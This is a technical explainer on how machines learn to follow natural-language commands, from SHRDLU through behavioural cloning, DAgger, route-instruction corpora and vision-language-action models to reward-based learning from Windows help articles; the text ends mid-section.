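# Learning to follow natural-language commands from recorded behaviour or known rewards, and why one instruction is often not enough

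## What does it take for a machine to act on a sentence?

Instruction following is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can carry out commands in ordinary language. The machine may be a robot arm in a kitchen, a simulated character in a maze or a program that operates other software. It has to turn words into a series of actions, and the right series depends on the surroundings as well as on the words. Researchers have mostly taught machines to do this by having them imitate recorded examples of people carrying out commands, or by letting them try actions and scoring the results.

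Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a red cup and a blue cup on it and a shelf beside it. Somebody types "put the cup on the shelf". A person in the room would probably work out which cup to move by noticing which one the speaker had just washed, or by asking. The arm has only a camera image, the positions of its joints and the six-word command.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

The arm chooses its next movement using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. The policy is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Strictly, $s$ is the state of the world, meaning every fact that affects what happens next. A real arm gets only an observation, such as a camera image, but many papers don't strictly distinguish the two. An action can be as small as moving the hand a centimetre to the left. Many current robot policies output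 a short sequence of such actions at once, called a chunk.

A policy of this form cannot follow instructions, because given the same table it produces the same movements whatever anyone has typed. A language-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, L)$, also takes the instruction $L$ as input, so "put the red cup on the shelf" and "put the blue cup on the shelf" can lead to different movements from the same starting picture. But the network may give $L$ no weight, in which case $\pi(a \mid s, L) = \pi(a \mid s)$ for every instruction and the typed command still has no effect.

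An episode is one attempt at the task, from the command until the cup is on the shelf, the cup breaks, or time runs out. Its trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions, which Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, write as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded while a person steers the arm through the task by remote control, or while an expert program performs it. Thousands of demonstrations, each paired with the instruction it carries out, form a supervised corpus.

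Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Roughly, training adjusts the network until the recorded action becomes probable, given the recorded observation and the instruction. This method doesn't require a written definition of success, but it does require someone who can do the task.

The alternative starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent did. In the standard definition, also used in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019), the rule assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. An agent that follows instructions needs a reward that also depends on the instruction, because the same movement can be right under one instruction and wrong under another. *DexWAC* (2026), a paper on robot hands, therefore makes the instruction $\ell$ a fourth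 argument and writes the reward at step $t$ as $r_t = r(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}, \ell)$, where $x$ is the state and $a$ is the action. In the cup example, the reward for "put the red cup on the shelf" could be 1 at the step when the red cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step, so putting the blue cup there would give a reward of 0.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act and making well-rewarded actions more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return,

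$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The expectation averages over instructions, starting scenes and chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cup that reaches the shelf at step 50 counts for about 0.61 and one that arrives at step 100 for about 0.37, so training favours the quicker route.

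A reward function is "known" when the designers can compute it during training. This is easy in a simulator, where the program already has the coordinates of both cups. On a real table, the system has to determine from a camera image whether the red cup is on the shelf. Co-Reyes and colleagues note that defining the goal can then mean building the same perception system that the learning was supposed to produce.

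"Put the cup on the shelf" is ambiguous when there is a red cup and a blue one, whether the policy learns from demonstrations or from a known reward. A demonstrator has to pick one of the cups, and an engineer who writes the reward has to decide whether the red cup, the blue cup or either one counts. In both cases a person resolves the ambiguity before training, and the policy learns that person's choice.

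### Grounding a command

Researchers call the link between words and the world "grounding", but they use the term in two senses that are easy to confuse. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding ‘Grounding’ in NLP*, observe that people who work on language technology use it for any link between text and data, or between text and something else, such as images. In cognitive science it means the process by which two speakers establish the shared knowledge they need to communicate successfully.

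Most work on robots starts from the linking sense. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues) gives the example of a robot told to drive over to receiving and pick up the tire pallet. To obey, the robot has to work out which place is "receiving" and which object is the pallet.

Following a command takes more than finding the right objects. Here, a command counts as grounded when its words change what the agent does in the way the speaker meant. An arm that reaches for the same cup whether the sentence contains "red" or "blue" fails because the colour word has no effect. An arm that responds to "blue" by moving more slowly fails because the word has the wrong effect. Given "put the cup on the shelf", an arm may correctly identify a cup, a shelf and the act of putting, yet still shelve the blue cup when the speaker wanted the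 red one. It lacks the shared knowledge that the cognitive scientists had in mind, in this case knowledge of which cup the conversation is about.

### From SHRDLU to learned policies

SHRDLU, an early program that acted on typed English, controlled a simulated arm among toy blocks and pyramids on a screen. Terry Winograd built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and coded all of its grounding, the links between words and the simulated world, by hand. He described the program in a report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), and in the journal *Cognitive Psychology* (1972).

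The program described in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) kept a list of symbolic facts about the scene (this block is red, that block supports a pyramid) and treated the meaning of a word as a procedure. The procedure for "grasp" checked whether the arm could move the object, then whether the hand already held it, then whether the hand held something else. If the hand held something else, the program looked for an empty spot on the table and put that thing down. The word "the" also had procedures, which looked for one particular object that the speaker could expect the listener to know about. When Winograd typed "grasp the pyramid" into a scene with three pyramids, the program replied that it did not understand which pyramid he meant. It accepted "the pyramid" later, after one of its own answers had mentioned a pyramid. A program built this way would presumably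 have asked about the two cups.

The program could also use the scene to resolve an ambiguous sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the blue pyramid that is on the block into the box, or putting the blue pyramid onto the block that is in the box. No blue pyramid was on a block at that moment, so the program rejected the first reading.

SHRDLU worked because its world was tiny and Winograd had written down everything in it. He acknowledged that people interpret sentences by asking what the speaker is getting at, and that the program did very little of this. Suppose someone asks where the furniture polish is and adds that he dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke. The listener knows that "it" means the bottle, because nobody polishes a broken table. If he asks for the tool box instead, "it" means the table. It is hard to see how anyone could write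 such knowledge down one rule at a time. SHRDLU also had a clean list of facts to work from, whereas a physical robot has to connect words to noisy percepts and physical actions, as Brown University's *Robots that Use Language* points out.

Later researchers learned the link between words and actions from data. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* still used a formal language as an intermediate step. Its trained parser turned a sentence into a probability distribution over small programs in a Robot Control Language, which the robot then ran against its representation of its surroundings. According to Luketina and colleagues, it later became common with deep learning to turn both the instruction and the observation into vectors of numbers and feed them directly to the policy. For example, *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions* (2017) uses one learned model that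 takes text and raw images as input and outputs actions.

Learning a policy removed the need for hand-written procedures, but it also removed the step at which SHRDLU counted the pyramids and stopped. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, L)$ always yields some action, and a robot arm in front of two cups can ask which one is meant only if its designers included asking a question among the available actions.

### Corpora, rewards and the single instruction

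Co-Reyes and colleagues divide earlier learning systems by the source of their training signal. They write that most used a large supervised corpus, citing eleven works published between 2006 and 2018, and that others used a known reward function, citing two.

The division is useful but loose. The corpus list includes *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009), whose system learned from rewards and needed few or no examples with annotated actions. In their conference slides, Branavan and colleagues present supervised learning as the conventional approach and trial and error as their own. The corpus list also includes two other papers with "reinforcement learning" in their titles: *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* and a 2017 paper by Oh and colleagues. One work, by Andreas and Klein,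 appears on both lists.

Some of this is the generalization usual in a related-work paragraph, and the sentence does say "typically". But the methods also overlap. Branavan and colleagues point out that if every training document comes with its correct actions, and the reward is 1 for reproducing them exactly and 0 for anything else, their reinforcement learning has the same objective as ordinary supervised training. Co-Reyes and colleagues themselves use rewards to train an expert for each training task, then train their language-conditioned policy to imitate the experts. So it is safer to use the division to ask what designers must have before training starts, recorded actions or a score they can compute, than to sort papers into two groups.

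Most of the systems also, in the words of Co-Reyes and colleagues, "consider the case of instruction following", in which the agent gets a description of the task and acts on it. A single instruction can be several sentences long. The Windows help articles that Branavan and colleagues used as instructions averaged more than four sentences and about ten actions each. But the text is fixed beforehand and doesn't change in response to what the agent does.

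In robotics, a single instruction still usually covers a whole task. *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) describes one instruction per trajectory as the conventional setting. In *CoachSI* (2026), an unassisted robot policy receives the same task instruction at every step of the episode, even when the task chains several skills together. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) lists RT-2 and OpenVLA among the policies that take one short instruction. Both are well-known vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that start from a pretrained model of images and text and learn to output robot actions. All three papers propose something more detailed, which is a reason to stress how common the simple arrangement is, but their descriptions agree.

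### Two ways for one instruction to fall short

Co-Reyes and colleagues begin with an advantage of language: someone who gives a command need not be able to perform the task, as a demonstrator must, or engineer a reward. The designers still need demonstrations or rewards to train the policy in the first place. Co-Reyes and colleagues set two claims against this advantage, which their abstract combines in one sentence but which are worth considering separately.

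One reason concerns intent. "A single instruction may be insufficient to fully communicate our intent", they write, giving the example of a person who wants a robot to put an object at a particular place on a table. It is easier to tell the robot which way to move than to define a coordinate in words. If there are two cups, "Put the cup on the shelf" is ambiguous, because the robot should act differently depending on which cup the speaker meant. The command is also underspecified if the speaker cares where on the shelf the cup ends up, because it doesn't give a position. Greater physical skill would not help the robot identify the right cup, though it might make a good guess if it had data on the speaker's habits.

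The other claim is that an agent may be unable to work out how to do a task from one instruction "even if it is very precise". Suppose the command is "put the red cup at the left end of the shelf, with the handle facing out", and this is all the speaker cares about. A robot arm may still close its gripper on the handle and tip the cup over, or push the cup against the edge of the shelf because nothing in its training showed it how high to lift. The command fully specifies the goal, but the agent can't turn it into movements. *Learning Diffusion Policy from Primitive Skills for Robot Manipulation* (2026) makes a closely related criticism of current policies, that an instruction for the whole task is too abstract to guide precise short-term actions.

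Better training could in principle teach the arm to lift a cup without tipping it, and then the precise command would be enough. But practice at lifting cups can't teach the arm which cup the user means when the command leaves out the word "red". A correction, which is a further sentence given during or after an attempt to change the behaviour, could help in either case. The user can supply missing intent with "the other one" or missing know-how with "lift it higher".

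## How does a policy learn from commands paired with recorded actions?

An engineer with a supervised corpus can train a policy much as one trains an image classifier, with the recorded action as the correct answer. If the corpus holds $N$ episodes, and episode $i$ comes with the instruction $L^i$, training looks for network weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t, L^i).$$

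Researchers often call this behavioural cloning. Each term in the sum is the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the action the demonstrator took. A probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6. One recorded action with probability 0.01 therefore lowers the sum as much as about 44 actions with probability 0.9.

The sum counts whatever the demonstrators did as correct. Suppose the command "put the cup on the shelf" comes with 100 nearly identical scenes, each with a red and a blue cup, and the demonstrators moved the red one in 70 of them. The sum is greatest when the policy moves the red cup with probability 0.7 and the blue one with probability 0.3. No term in the sum marks the command as ambiguous, and none requires the policy to use $L$ when the picture alone predicts the action.

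The sum also covers only situations that came up in the demonstrations, and this causes trouble once the policy acts for itself.

### Small errors in long episodes

A policy's mistakes affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change which photograph comes next. If a robot arm moves its gripper a centimetre too far left, the next camera image changes too. Demonstrators seldom make that error, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do from that position. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it may take the arm into a situation even less like those in the recordings.

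Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. An episode lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is now the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$, so a low value is good, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Then

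$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the policy can err at any of $T$ steps, so the probability that it ever departs from the expert is at most $T\epsilon$. The other arises because, after the first departure, the policy may face situations that no demonstration covered and, in the worst case, incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in the states the expert visits. The bound still allows 10 units of extra cost in an episode whose maximum is 100, and doubling the episode's length quadruples the extra cost allowed. This is a worst case, and a policy will do better in a task where it can easily recover from mistakes. But Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. So a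 low error rate on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy will work when it runs.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a policy on those demonstrations. The policy then controls the robot and wanders off course in its own way. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken, but doesn't take control. The engineer adds these situations and actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set and repeats the process. Finally, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

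In the cup example, the first policy drifts left, and the expert labels the pictures taken during the drift with a movement to the right. The next policy is trained on these examples of drifting and how to recover from it.

Early policies can be so poor that they visit situations no later policy would reach. The expert may therefore control a random fraction of the steps, and this fraction must shrink over the rounds. The simplest version, in which the expert controls only the first round, often did best in the experiments.

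After enough rounds (the number grows roughly with $T$), and with unlimited data in each round, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy over the situations from all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. If the wrong action smashes the cup, the recovery that DAgger teaches is impossible, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

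Ross and colleagues tested the method on two games, using a human expert for steering a car in Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program for playing Super Mario Bros. It outperformed earlier methods on both. A program can label any number of game screens with little effort, whereas a person has to judge, picture by picture, what he or she would have done while the learned policy was driving. In instruction following, the person must also remember the command, since the right way back to the shelf depends on which cup the speaker asked for.

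### A corpus of route instructions

Early instruction-following systems had far less data than a neural network needs, and most used some formal structure to get from the sentence to the action. Several of them used the same corpus, one after another, so we can follow one complete system from the raw sentence to the last step and then see what its successors improved.

MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006), in *Walk the Talk*, collected 786 route instructions from six people in three virtual buildings. Each building had forty locations and seven long hallways with distinct floors, such as brick or grass, plus shorter hallways with cement floors. Pictures of butterflies, fish or the Eiffel Tower hung on the walls, and chairs, lamps and easels stood at some intersections. The participants explored in a first-person view and never saw a map. Once they could find their way efficiently between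 seven named positions, they typed directions from memory from each position to each of the others.

Thirty-six other people then tried to follow the directions. After MacMahon and colleagues removed training routes, duplicates and empty descriptions, 682 instructions remained, averaging about 35 words each. Six people attempted each one. Even these human readers reached and recognised the intended place in only 69% of the trials.

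MARCO, the program that MacMahon and colleagues built for the same task, succeeded in 61%. It did not learn from data; the team wrote the rules that turned phrases into actions, and in this test also gave the program parse trees that people had checked by hand. Much of its success came from inferring steps that the writers had left out. "Go down the brick hallway" requires a turn if the follower faces another way, and "at the end of the hall, turn right" requires a walk to the end first. When the team switched off these inferences and MARCO carried out only the explicit actions, its success fell to 28%. On instructions that human followers had rated as excellent, the full program did about as well as people (84% against 85%), but on the worst ones it succeeded in 16% and people in 33%.

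### Learning from a sentence and a path

Chen and Mooney (2011), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, tested whether a program could learn to do this from watching the human followers, with no rules about English. They used 706 of the instructions. The average instruction had five sentences and took about ten actions to carry out, where an action is a left turn, a right turn or a move to the next intersection. Because that is a lot to learn from at once, they split the instructions into 3,236 single sentences, each with about two actions. They matched sentences to stretches of path by hand, using what the majority of followers had done and their own knowledge of the map. They dropped close to 300 sentences that matched no action, mostly remarks such as "This is position 4".

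Each training example had a sentence, the path that went with it and a description of the surroundings, but not the sentence's meaning. If a follower hears "turn to face the sofa" and turns left, the command could have meant to turn left, to look at the sofa, or to look down the blue hallway behind it. Chen and Mooney treat the meaning as a hidden plan that produced the path, and their system has to infer that plan before it can learn anything about the language.

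The crudest guess is a *basic plan*, which lists only the movements, in this case "turn left". This suits sentences such as "walk forward two steps", but it leaves out the sofa. The system can also replay the movements in the simulator and record everything the follower would have seen after each one. This produces a *landmarks plan*, in which the follower turns left and then checks that there is a sofa in front, a blue floor ahead, a fish on the wall and so on. This plan includes the sofa, but also many details that the speaker never mentioned.

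To remove the excess, the system builds a dictionary. For each word or pair of neighbouring words $w$, it gathers the plans of all the sentences that contain $w$ and repeatedly compares them to find the fragments they have in common. It then gives each candidate fragment $g$ a score,

$$\text{Score}(w, g) = p(g \mid w) - p(g \mid \neg w),$$

the frequency of the fragment in plans whose sentence contains the word, minus its frequency in the other plans. Suppose a sofa turns up in 90% of the plans whose sentence includes "sofa" and in 10% of the rest. The score is 0.8, well above the 0.4 that Chen and Mooney required for an entry. A forward step might appear in 70% of the first group and 65% of the second, and its score of 0.05 would rule it out as a meaning of "sofa". The subtraction is there to stop the dictionary from filling up with things that are simply everywhere.

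For each training sentence, the system then marks the fragments of the landmarks plan that correspond to a word in the sentence and deletes the rest. For "turn to face the sofa", this should leave a turn with no specified direction, followed by a check that the sofa is in front. Removing "left" improves the plan because it now also works in a room where the sofa is on the right.

Chen and Mooney compared these inferred plans with plans they wrote by hand. They used an F1 score, which combines how much of the inferred plan is correct with how much of the correct plan it contains. Refined plans scored 78, basic plans 66 and unrefined landmarks plans 59.

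The pairs of sentence and refined plan then served as supervised data for a semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into a formal language. The parser was trained with KRISP, an existing learner chosen because it copes well with noisy examples. For each rule in the plan language's grammar, KRISP trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the rule applies to a given stretch of words. It then uses these estimates to assemble the most probable complete plan. The parser translates a new sentence into a plan, and MARCO's execution module carries it out, observing its surroundings as it moves. This is not strictly the objective at the head of the section, because the learner fits plans to sentences and a hand-built executor chooses the movements, but the learning still relies on commands paired with the behaviour that carried them out.

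Chen and Mooney trained on two of the buildings and tested in the third. They counted a trial as a success only if the follower stopped at exactly the right place and, for single sentences, also faced the right way.

| Source of the plans or actions | Single sentences | Whole routes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical action patterns, no use of the words | 11.08% | 2.15% |
| Parser trained on basic plans | 56.99% | 13.99% |
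| Parser trained on landmarks plans | 21.95% | 2.66% |
| Parser trained on refined plans | 54.40% | 16.18% |
| Parser trained on hand-written plans | 58.29% | 26.15% |
| MARCO, with its own hand-built language rules | 77.87% | 55.69% |
| Human followers | not measured | 69.64% |

Every unrefined plan in the landmarks row leads to the correct destination on the route it came from, because the system made the plan by replaying that route. But a parser trained on these plans performs terribly in a new building. A plan can reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly and still misrepresent what the sentence meant, and the error only shows up in a different place.

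### Why whole routes fail more often

Some drop from the 54.40% success rate on single sentences to 16.18% on whole routes was inevitable, because a misread sentence leaves the follower in the wrong place or facing the wrong way, and it starts the next sentence from there. If each of five sentences succeeded independently with a probability of 0.544, a whole route would succeed less than 5% of the time, which is under a third of the actual rate.

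Part of the reason is probably that the single-sentence test is stricter, since it also checks which way the follower faces at the end. Routes also vary in length, and the short ones raise the average. The executor can recover from some mistakes as well. If the instruction is to walk two steps to the chair and the chair is three steps away, MARCO's module can still stop at the chair. This works only if the plan mentions the chair, which would explain why refined plans do better than basic ones on whole routes but slightly worse on single sentences.

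Some of the remaining failures were due to wrong directions, which the writers had given from memory. These mistakes are also one reason people failed on 30% of the routes. But even the parser trained on perfect, hand-written plans succeeded only 26.15% of the time, so better inference of the hidden plans would not have closed most of the gap to the human followers.

Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), working on the same corpus in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, attribute the drop partly to cascading errors. They also note that easy sentences such as "turn left" recur constantly and raise the single-sentence average, whereas a whole route is likely to contain at least one hard sentence.

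### How much did people have to label?

Chen and Mooney describe their approach as learning from observation with no prior linguistic knowledge. Their parser did start with none, but they aligned sentences with paths by hand, which is a light form of labelling. Other systems of the period needed more labelling, or a different kind.

Tellex, Kollar and colleagues used much more annotation in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. They showed 45 people on a crowdsourcing site videos of a simulated forklift and asked each to type a command that would make an expert driver do what the video showed. They collected an average of 13 commands for each of 22 videos. The team then marked the phrases in every command by hand and linked each phrase about an object or place to the matching object or place in the simulated warehouse. For "put the tire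 pallet on the truck", they told the learner which pallet and which truck. Only the links between verbs and the forklift's movements came automatically, from the simulator's log.

Because the learner has these links, it never has to guess a hidden plan. It fits weights on features, such as whether one object supports another when the phrase contains "on", so that the true pairing of words and things scores higher than a random one. Given a new command, it searches for the objects, places and movements that together fit the words best. Its error levelled off after about 1,000 of the 3,000 labelled phrases, a small number by today's standards.

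Human judges watched the resulting videos and decided that the forklift had carried out 47% of the test commands. For comparison, they decided the same for 91% of commands when shown the videos that had originally prompted them, and for 28% when the forklift searched sensibly but scored its options at random. These results are not comparable with those on the route corpus, where success meant stopping at an exact location.

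The judges accepted 63% of the 30 commands that the program rated as most likely to be right. Tellex and colleagues suggest that the robot could use this rating to decide when to ask for confirmation before acting. The rating would be a learned substitute for Winograd's count of the pyramids, though their forklift didn't yet ask anything.

Artzi and Zettlemoyer instead used few labels. They hand-labelled the words of 12 instruction sequences to get a starting dictionary of 141 entries. For the rest, the learner needed only a test that returns 1 if a series of actions is acceptable and 0 if not. One version of the test accepted only actions that matched the recorded path, while the other accepted any actions that ended at the recorded final position.

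Their learner proposes many readings of a sentence, executes each in the simulated building and applies the test. It adds the word meanings from the best readings that passed to its dictionary, then adjusts its weights so that the readings that passed rank above those that failed. Because it executes the readings while still choosing among them, it can use the surroundings to work out what a word means. In this corpus, "chair" could refer to a chair, a sofa or a barstool, and a reading that requires a chair fails if none is in sight.

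With full paths, this system got 65.28% of single sentences and 31.93% of whole routes right, about twice Chen and Mooney's rate on whole routes. With final positions alone, its accuracy was surprisingly similar, at 64.25% and 30.9%.

Seeing full paths rather than only final positions helped the learner interpret sentences correctly. On a cleaned version of the corpus, Artzi and Zettlemoyer compared the learned interpretation of each sentence with one written by hand. The learner that saw full paths matched 51% of them exactly, and the learner that saw only final positions matched 44%, although the two were almost equally good at carrying out single sentences. Evidently, a learner trained on behaviour can misinterpret a sentence and still carry it out correctly.

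The cleaned corpus kept only instructions that people could follow, each with a correct path, and success on whole routes rose to 58%. Removing bad directions explains some of the rise, but I would not attribute all of it to that. The test sentences were a random sample of the corpus, so the learner had probably already seen the test buildings in training, whereas the earlier experiments had held back an entire building.

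Their system also handled omissions and ambiguities with fixed rules of thumb. If two chairs were visible, "the chair" meant the one nearer and in front, and "go forward" meant the shortest move that fitted the words. The system could also insert unstated turns and walks, as MARCO had. When Artzi and Zettlemoyer disabled this, its success rate on whole routes in development tests fell from 59% to 38%.

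### Inside a vision-language-action model

All of these systems operated in small worlds with a list of known objects. A current vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from camera pixels and needs no plan language. Many comparisons include $\pi_{0.5}$ (2025), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Jiang, Cao and colleagues describe it in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) as a pretrained vision-language backbone coupled to an "action expert" that generates chunks of continuous actions by flow matching.

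The camera pictures and the instruction are cut into small pieces called tokens, which the backbone turns into internal vectors. Because the backbone was already trained on images and text, it starts with some association between the word "cup" and pictures of cups. Chen and Mooney's learner had to work out such associations for every noun from a few thousand sentences. But ordinary images and text don't specify how far to rotate a particular wrist joint, so a dedicated part of the network, the action expert, uses the backbone's vectors to output the movements.

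Training the action expert to output the recorded movements directly, with a penalty on the squared difference, can go wrong when demonstrators disagree. Suppose a bottle stands between the arm and the cup, and half of the demonstrators reached around it on the left and half on the right. The output with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the two paths, which goes straight through the bottle.

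Flow matching avoids averaging by having the network turn random noise into an action in small steps. Let $A$ be a recorded chunk of actions, written as a list of numbers, and $z$ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training picks a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$A_\lambda = \lambda A + (1-\lambda) z.$$

The network sees the mixture, the value of $\lambda$, the observation $o$ and the instruction $L$, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded chunk. In its usual form, the loss is

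$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(A_\lambda, \lambda, o, L) - (A - z)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Suppose a chunk contains a single number, a movement of 3 centimetres, and the noise is −1. Halfway along, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture is 1 and the correct answer is 4. Half of the way remains, so adding half of 4 to the mixture gives 3, the recorded movement.

When the robot runs, there is no recorded chunk, so the action expert starts from fresh noise. It predicts a direction, moves a short way along it, and repeats this from each new point for a number of steps to produce a chunk of actions. Depending on the starting noise, the resulting path can pass to the left or right of the bottle. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes a new picture and begins again.

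The loss no longer contains a log-probability, but like the behavioural cloning objective, it trains the policy to reproduce what the demonstrator did, given the picture and the instruction. Errors can therefore compound here too. Chunks probably help a little, because a policy that chooses many movements at a time makes fewer separate decisions per episode, but it may also react later to a slipping cup.

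Other recent policies differ more in their components than in their principle. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a vision-language module followed by a separate network that generates motor actions by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. World-action models add a second training task, predicting how the camera picture will change. The rationale is that video shows how objects move when pushed. *JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined loss of one such model as a weighted sum, $\lambda_v \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$, where the $\lambda$s are here fixed weights. Fast-WAM, which JEPA-WAM builds on, trains on both tasks but skips the video prediction when it controls the robot.

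### One sentence per episode

All these models still train on language paired with behaviour, as in MacMahon's corpus, but with much less language for each action. MacMahon's writers produced about 35 words for a route of about ten actions. A robot episode can pair one short sentence with hundreds of pictures and movements, and the same sentence recurs in every episode of the task. Liu and colleagues argue that this imbalance lets policies recognise the task from the scene instead of the words. It also gives them little practice with more detailed guidance.

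A policy can learn a set of tasks from a modest amount of robot data. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,370 demonstrations from a real robot, covering 11 tabletop tasks, with 80 for each task that involved handing over an object and 150 for each of the others. Their model then succeeded in 87.3% of trials with familiar scenes and familiar wording, while neither of two existing policies trained on the same demonstrations ($\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, and Fast-WAM) got above 77.3%. However, all three started from networks already trained on far larger collections of images or video.

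Teams can record movements first and add written descriptions later. Tellex and colleagues showed people a forklift's movements, then had them type commands. A later method, DIAL, uses pretrained vision-language models to extend labels to robot demonstrations that have none. This is useful because written annotations are expensive, as Liu and colleagues note.

I think labels of this kind have a drawback, because the person or program writing them already has a record of how the episode ended. A label may describe what happened accurately and still differ from what someone who wanted that outcome would have typed beforehand. If a video shows the arm putting a red cup on the shelf, "put the cup on the shelf" is an accurate label, but someone who wanted the red cup there might have specified the colour.

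Liu and colleagues enrich the labels with generated pictures. For each training instruction, they had an image generator draw 1,024 pictures of the finished task. During training, the policy received the instruction together with one of these pictures, chosen at random and compressed into a short code. When the instructions were reworded, the policy succeeded in 80.9% of trials, while the better of the two comparison policies succeeded in 66.4%. The pictures are a plausible cause of the improvement over Fast-WAM, because the model keeps Fast-WAM's training objective and much of its structure.

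### Success rates on LIBERO

Laboratories have different robot arms, tables and cups, so many policy comparisons use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks with written instructions. Its Spatial suite varies the arrangement of the scene, Object varies the object to move, Goal varies the goal, and Long has tasks with more steps. Jiang and colleagues ran two VLAs and two world-action models on all four suites with the original instructions.

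| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 98.2% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 98.5% |

Three of the four policies do worst on Long, as expected if errors build up over an episode, but LingBot-VA's score does not drop there. Otherwise, the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the policies well. RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, distinguishes them better. In its standard setting, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 72.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 69.5%, while the two world-action models succeeded in 91.9% and 92.9%.

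These are nominal success rates, meaning that each scene came with its usual instruction. They show that the policies can pick things up and put them where the task requires. They are poor evidence that the policies follow the instructions, because when Jiang and colleagues named a different object in the same LIBERO scene, all four policies usually went for the original one.

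## How can a known reward function replace recorded actions?

Written instructions are much easier to find than recordings of people carrying them out. Microsoft's support website, for example, explained in ordinary English how to change security settings or delete temporary folders in Windows, but somebody would have had to add the matching clicks by hand. Branavan and colleagues trained a policy on these articles by letting it try clicks in Windows 2000 while a program scored each attempt.

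### A help article as a series of choices

The policy chooses its next click based on what is on the screen and how far it has got in the text. Its state has four parts, $s = (\mathcal{E}, d, j, W)$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, which consists of the visible buttons, menus and text boxes, with their labels and positions. The document is $d$, the number of the current sentence is $j$, and $W$ contains the words of that sentence that earlier actions have used.

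An action consists of some unused words from the sentence, a command (left-click, right-click, double-click or type) and an object on the screen. Branavan (2012), in *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, gives the example "click Run, and press OK after typing secpol.msc in the open box". The policy should first left-click the menu item "Run", which opens a dialog box. It must then skip ahead in the sentence and type "secpol.msc" into the box before going back to press OK. Because $W$ records which words have been used, the phrase about Run can't trigger a second click. The policy assigns words that describe no action to a null command.

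The policy gives each candidate action $a$ the probability

$$p(a \mid s;\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')}}.$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features (4,438 in the Windows experiments), and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Most features are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the object appeared after the last click, or whether the selected words include "click" and the command is a left-click. One feature is a number that measures how closely a word's spelling matches the object's label. For each candidate action, the policy multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. It then converts the totals into probabilities. There were about 27 candidates at each step, and training began with small random weights.

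### From a score to an update

Let $h$ be the history, or trajectory, of one attempt, and let $r(h)$ be its reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

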